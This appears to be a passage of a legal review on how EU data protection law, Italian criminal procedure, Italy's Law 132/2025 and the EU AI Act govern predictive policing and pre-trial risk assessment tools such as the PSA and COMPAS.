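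Lynskey distinguishes forecasts about people from forecasts about places. Police in Chicago made forecasts about people when they analysed the networks of those they had arrested and compiled a "heat list" of people likely to be involved in serious crime. They sent people on the list letters about the charges they could face if they offended. Article 11 would apply to a European force's use of such a list only if the listing was solely automated and its effects were serious enough. The Working Party's guidance gives increased surveillance as a typical adverse effect, so a list that automatically triggered surveillance would probably qualify. The AI Act has separate rules on such predictions.

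It is harder to determine how the law applies to forecasts about places. PredPol, a program that predicted where crimes would happen, borrowed its method from earthquake science. A burglary makes another one nearby more likely, just as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. The program used no names, so it is doubtful whether its data were personal.

Information is personal if it relates to an identifiable person, and the Court of Justice has interpreted both parts of this test broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), it held that information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. A crime map could relate to the people in an area through its purpose, which is to influence how police treat them. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court accepted that a website operator could identify a visitor indirectly, with help from the authorities and the visitor's internet provider. Police could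 similarly identify people by combining the location of a crime with camera footage or phone records. Lynskey concludes that the data are probably personal, but an earlier judgment, *YS* (2014), took a narrower view, and the Court has not clearly abandoned it.

A second obstacle is that Article 11 requires an effect on the individual. Calling a neighbourhood a crime hotspot may stigmatise everyone who lives there, but Lynskey is unsure whether a collective harm is enough or whether each person must show individual harm. The decision must also be solely automated. If software sends a patrol to a street and an officer then chooses to stop someone, the officer has made the decision about that person, so Article 11(1) would usually not cover the stop, even though it would not have happened without the forecast.

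Lynskey concludes that the protection is precarious. States can pass a law to authorise automated decisions, and authorities can dispute how much human involvement or harm a case requires. Some data also come from outside the police, such as the postcode profiles from the data company Experian that HART used. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, reported that these profiles included a category called "Asian Heritage". Lynskey considers such data at least indirectly discriminatory, which raises the question of whether using them is compatible with Article 11(3).

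### How the ban works in practice

The shadow report by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues gives some evidence of what has happened since. EDRi commissioned it to influence the European Commission's review of the directive. It covers Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia, and most of the research dates from 2023 and 2024.

None of the five countries had a detailed enough legal basis for police to analyse large data sets, and all were secretive about their practices. In France, where police used predictive systems and algorithmic video surveillance, the researchers found little attention to the directive's additional requirements for new technologies. Slovenian law let police run automated searches of fingerprints, photographs and DNA profiles only for a specific investigation, not for predictive policing.

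Germany is the clearest test of Article 11. Police in Hesse, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia used platforms that combine information from different databases and are based on Gotham, a product of the American company Palantir. The researchers found that Article 11 had no noticeable effect on these practices or on the laws behind them. German authorities maintained that the software only supported and prepared human decisions. *SCHUFA* puts that argument in doubt, at least where officers draw strongly on the results.

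German constitutional law did restrict automated data analysis by the police. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the provisions on such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg because they did not set a high enough threshold for using such far-reaching systems. Such a threshold applies as soon as the police run the analysis, whether or not an officer makes the final decision.

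## What protects a defendant when a judge uses a tool but makes the decision?

When a judge weighs a risk score with other facts and gives written reasons, the decision normally falls outside Article 11's ban on solely automated decisions. The defendant then depends on criminal procedure, fair-trial law and newer laws on AI for protection. In *Forecasting the future while investigating the past*, Quattrocolo (2021) examined this situation in pre-trial detention, where judges have to predict behaviour with or without software.

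### Predictions and presumptions

Unlike a criminal trial, a detention decision concerns what someone might do next as well as what they did. Italian law allows detention only if there is evidence of guilt and a specific risk that the suspect will tamper with evidence, flee or commit a serious offence. Detention must also be proportionate and a last resort. Quattrocolo points out that the law seldom gives judges precise criteria for these predictions. Judges also make them early in the case, when the file contains little. In Italy, according to her 2021 account, they do so before meeting the suspect.

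Legislators have traditionally dealt with this difficulty through presumptions. In 1991 Italy amended Article 275(3) of its Code of Criminal Procedure for a list of organised crimes. If there was evidence of guilt, the law presumed a risk unless the suspect disproved it. It then presumed that only detention could contain that risk, and the suspect could not contest this second presumption. One purpose was to spare judges from having to give precise reasons, and possibly from retaliation by powerful criminal groups.

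Parliament greatly extended the list in 2009, adding crimes unrelated to organised crime. The Constitutional Court began to narrow the rule in 2010, partly because the Italian constitution treats liberty as the norm. When Quattrocolo wrote, the strict version still applied to mafia membership, terrorism and sedition.

Quattrocolo compares these presumptions with statistical models, since both infer an unknown fact from known ones. A model at least applies a scientific theory, whereas a presumption applies a legal assumption that may never have been validated. She considers presumptions hard to reconcile with a fair trial because a rebuttable one shifts the burden of proof to the defendant, and an irrebuttable one prevents defendants from showing that their case is different.

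### Article 220(2)

Quattrocolo argued before 2021 that Italian courts should not use risk assessment tools at trial or before it. Article 220(2) of the Code of Criminal Procedure bars psycho-criminological expert evidence before sentencing. Risk assessment tools grew out of psycho-criminological research, so in her view the bar covers them too.

Her reading treats a score as expert evidence in another form, which is consistent with her advice to look at the algorithm rather than the machine. Lasagni and Contissa (2020), in *When it is (also) algorithms and AI that decide on criminal matters*, describe COMPAS, an American program that draws on 137 questions about a person's personality and history. Her reading fits COMPAS better than it fits a tool that only counts convictions and missed hearings, because the COMPAS questionnaire resembles a psychological assessment much more than such a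 count does.

Under Article 274 of the code, Italian judges must already consider a suspect's personality when they assess the risk of further offences, and must infer it from conduct and previous convictions. A simple tool gives each of these facts a weight, and the weights come from research on other people. The tool therefore does more than organise facts that the judge has to consider anyway, although a prosecutor could argue otherwise.

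### The American evidence

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of these simpler tools. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, promoted its development, and it came into use in 2013. Quattrocolo counted 28 US jurisdictions that used it, including three states. Its designers reported building it from 750,000 cases in about 300 jurisdictions.

The PSA needs no interview because it uses nine factors from official records: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six facts about past convictions, imprisonment and missed hearings. The designers left out race, ethnicity and geography, which they said would not make the predictions more accurate. The tool separately estimates the risk that the person will miss a hearing, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime.

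Only four factors count towards the risk of missing a hearing: a pending charge, a prior conviction, missed hearings in the past two years and older missed hearings. A suspect's home, job and family make no difference. The federal Pretrial Risk Assessment tool (PTRA), released in 2010, uses 11 factors, including personal circumstances such as employment, education, housing and citizenship. Its original data came from about 200,000 federal cases in which defendants were released between 2001 and 2007.

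The best evidence for these tools in Quattrocolo's article is a 2017 study by Amaryllis Austin, which compared the PTRA with the presumptions in favour of detention that US federal law has had since 1984. Those presumptions depend largely on the charge. Austin found that the PTRA was more nuanced and better at identifying high-risk defendants.

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions in 2011. According to Megan Stevenson's 2018 study, which Quattrocolo cites, more defendants were at first released without having to pay, but within two years the effect had reversed and detention rates were higher than before the reform. The later switch to the PSA had no significant effect on release rates.

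Quattrocolo also doubted the tools' predictions. Researchers had studied the causes of reoffending for a century, but she found no sufficiently convincing independent research showing that the factors in the PSA and the PTRA predict flight. It was also unclear whether the tools outperformed judges, whose own predictions are hard to measure. When an American defendant is detained, the judge may have thought flight was likely, or may have set bail in the mistaken belief that the defendant could afford it.

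The PSA illustrates Quattrocolo's distinction between explanation and justification. Lasagni and Contissa report that its creators published the weight of each factor, partly in response to criticism of COMPAS, whose owner keeps such details secret. A defendant can therefore recalculate a PSA score. But knowing that two missed hearings raised the score does not show that the score is a sound measure of flight risk.

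Even a well-validated score describes a group. Suppose that 20 of every 100 people with a certain score miss a hearing. The judge cannot tell from the score whether this defendant is more like the 20 or the 80. A judge who detains everyone with that score to prevent 20 missed hearings also detains 80 people who would have come to court.

### What changed in 2021

In 2021, Quattrocolo wrote that she was "still convinced" of her reading of Article 220(2), but she had come to think that accurate detention decisions depend more on better-informed judges than on better legal formulas. Validated standards from outside the law might help a judge assess the individual case and might reduce the number of people in detention.

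Much of Quattrocolo's optimism was about information rather than scores. For example, digital analysis could show a judge that a suspect's family circumstances make flight extremely unlikely, which the PSA would miss. She suggested that giving judges accurate information could reduce the need for both presumptions and risk assessment tools.

Under Quattrocolo's conditions, someone must check that the information is reliable and neutral, and the software must be designed specifically for criminal proceedings, with attention to fundamental rights. Any standards that guide the judge must also be accurate and validated, and the judge must still give full reasons.

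Quattrocolo regards detention as compatible with the presumption of innocence if it protects the proceedings, for instance by preventing flight or tampering with evidence. She sees detention to prevent crime as the main threat to the presumption. This limits how useful the PSA could be on her approach, since two of its three predictions concern new crimes. The third serves a purpose she accepts, but she found that it had the weakest scientific support.

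A digital profile of a suspect's life also carries risks that a nine-factor score does not. It requires the authorities to collect far more personal data, and the same information can count against the suspect. Relatives abroad, for example, might suggest that the suspect has somewhere to flee. This kind of profiling comes under the Law Enforcement Directive even when a judge makes the decision, though Quattrocolo does not discuss data protection law in the article.

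### Reasons and remedies

The requirement that judges give full reasons may be the hardest protection to enforce. Quattrocolo cites the Italian scholar Marcello Daniele, who foresaw in 2019 that risk assessment tools might replace judges' reasoning in detention decisions or make it less important.

A 2015 Italian reform required judges to give extremely precise reasons for pre-trial measures, with long lists of points to cover. Quattrocolo reports that it neither improved judicial control nor reduced detention rates or the number of appeals. If a detailed statutory duty had so little effect, a general duty to explain how a score influenced the decision may not achieve much either.

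Weak reasons also make a decision harder to appeal. In Italy, a suspect can challenge detention before a court that re-examines the merits and then before the Supreme Court. The defence can produce a lease if the judge relied on the suspect's lack of a fixed address, but to contest a score it has to show that the data were wrong, that the tool does not work or that this suspect is an exception.

Lasagni and Contissa ask what counts as an effective remedy against a wholly or partly automated decision, including decisions that Article 11 leaves out. In their view, the right to a fair hearing in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights presupposes an assessment of the accused's specific position. A court may consider comparable cases, but it must still give reasons specific to the defendant.

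Lasagni and Contissa also argue that a score can turn into a presumption. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted presumptions in criminal law if they stay within reasonable limits. Lasagni and Contissa take this to mean that the defendant must have an effective way to rebut them. A secret risk score might be impossible to rebut in practice. The tool would then recreate the problem that Quattrocolo finds in Article 275(3), but there would be no statute for a constitutional court to strike down.

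Their best-known example is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. The sentencing court had used the risk-assessment tool COMPAS, although its developer had designed it to support probation. Nobody had validated it for Wisconsin's population, and critics had said it discriminated against African Americans. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score could not be the determining factor. The ruling preserved the judge's formal role, but the defendant still could not find out how the program weighed his answers.

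Contini and Velicogna (2024), in *AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings*, suggest a more practical test. Courts can safely use even an unaccountable system if judges can check its outputs against its inputs. A judge can check an automatic transcript by listening to the recording. A judge can also recalculate a PSA score, although this would reveal only mistakes in the data or the sum. A prediction about one person is harder to check. The court may learn whether the prediction was right if the judge releases the suspect, but nobody finds out whether a detained suspect would have fled.

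### Italy's Law 132/2025

Italy has since regulated AI in the courts through Law 132/2025, which entered into force on 10 October 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025). Article 15 reserves for judges all decisions on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting rulings.

Lawyers disagree about whether this stops a judge from consulting AI on those matters. Gianluca Grasso, a Court of Cassation judge quoted in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Italy* (2026), holds that the law allows no AI in evaluating evidence or in judicial reasoning. Galgani reads the law more permissively in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”* (2026). The original bill would have allowed AI "exclusively" for organising and simplifying judicial work and for legal research. Parliament dropped that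 wording, and Galgani concludes that judges may use AI more widely as long as they remain responsible for the decision.

Grasso's reading would bar a judge from using a flight-risk score at all. Article 15 would permit it under Galgani's reading, but the defence could still object under Article 220(2) if Quattrocolo interprets that provision correctly. The question was largely theoretical in June 2026, because none of the Italian tools that the Blavatnik School of Government listed gave judges a score for a suspect's risk of fleeing or reoffending.

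In an article published in February 2026, Quattrocolo calls Law 132/2025 an "ordinary" instrument to govern the "extraordinary". Galgani cites the article when discussing how AI tools can transform the way people reason, often without their noticing. Galgani also objects that the law lets the Ministry of Justice regulate and authorise AI in the courts without giving a formal role to the High Council of the Judiciary, the body that protects judges' independence. She says Quattrocolo has very similar concerns. If the executive chooses the software, it can influence how judges work without interfering in any particular case.

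Much of the detail depends on government decrees. Galgani, again citing Quattrocolo, thinks Parliament gave the government so little guidance that these decrees will create new rules rather than just implement the law. On 24 June, one draft, the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), went to the Senate for an opinion. According to Galgani, it would require a qualified person to review AI output before the police act on it in a way that affects someone's legal position, and to leave a traceable record.

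A record of the review could also matter in detention cases, because the defence could ask for it. The judge in these cases decides early, largely on material from the investigation, and may not know that software helped the police select a suspect or connect several crimes.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI and regulates others as high-risk. It prohibits AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on personality traits and characteristics (Entcheva and Mazilescu, 2024). This ban, in Article 5(1)(d), has applied since 2 February 2025.

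In Article 11 of the directive, "solely" refers to human involvement, but in Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act it refers to what the prediction is based on, so a judge's involvement does not make a prohibited tool lawful. However, the ban covers only predictions of crime, so it does not apply to a program that predicts only whether someone will flee or miss a hearing.

Many other tools in this field are high-risk, meaning they are lawful under strict conditions. The Blavatnik School of Government lists as high-risk some systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending, systems that profile people during investigations, and systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to the facts. Software that compiled the kind of digital profile Quattrocolo imagined in 2021 could also be high-risk. *A Typology of Automated Law Enforcement Systems Under EU Law* describes systems that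 collect and assess data for criminal investigations as high-risk in principle.

Some risk assessment tools may not count as AI. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an AI system must be able to infer how to generate outputs. A program that only adds up fixed points for nine factors might not meet that definition, and a paper form would not. Quattrocolo warns that an algorithm can take away a judge's discretion even without a computer, and her warning applies to both the program and the form.

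Article 14 requires high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight. The people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much and disregard its output. Galgani doubts that judges can do this alone. In experiments, people sometimes trust algorithmic advice too much and sometimes distrust it without good reason, and she sees no reason to think judges do significantly better. She discusses a proposal for specialist bodies that would help design court systems, require evidence before courts adopt them and review their use regularly.

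These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes policing and justice. The postponement was part of the same package as the GDPR amendments still under negotiation. Galgani points out that the delay could also lengthen the period in which the Italian Ministry of Justice may authorise supervised trials of uncertified tools.

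Quattrocolo wrote about the AI Act in a January 2025 article, "Intelligenza artificiale e processo penale". Galgani reports that she criticised the Act for addressing mainly the market rather than the institutions responsible for protecting fundamental rights. The criticism matters in a detention hearing because the Act regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate products, and has no rule requiring a court to ignore the output of a system that breaches the Act.

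Article 86 comes closest to giving the defendant a remedy. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or similarly affect them, and they must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 11 of the directive, Article 86 can cover a decision that a judge makes with the help of a score. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so a defendant may struggle to rely on it before the postponed rules take effect.

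*AI adrift between regulation and implementation of AI in criminal procedure* warns that this right may not be enough in criminal cases, where defendants need to challenge and cross-examine the evidence. A court could comply by telling a suspect that a high flight-risk score weighed heavily in favour of detention, without giving the defence the means to test that score. According to the article, national reforms of criminal law are likely to fill the gap.
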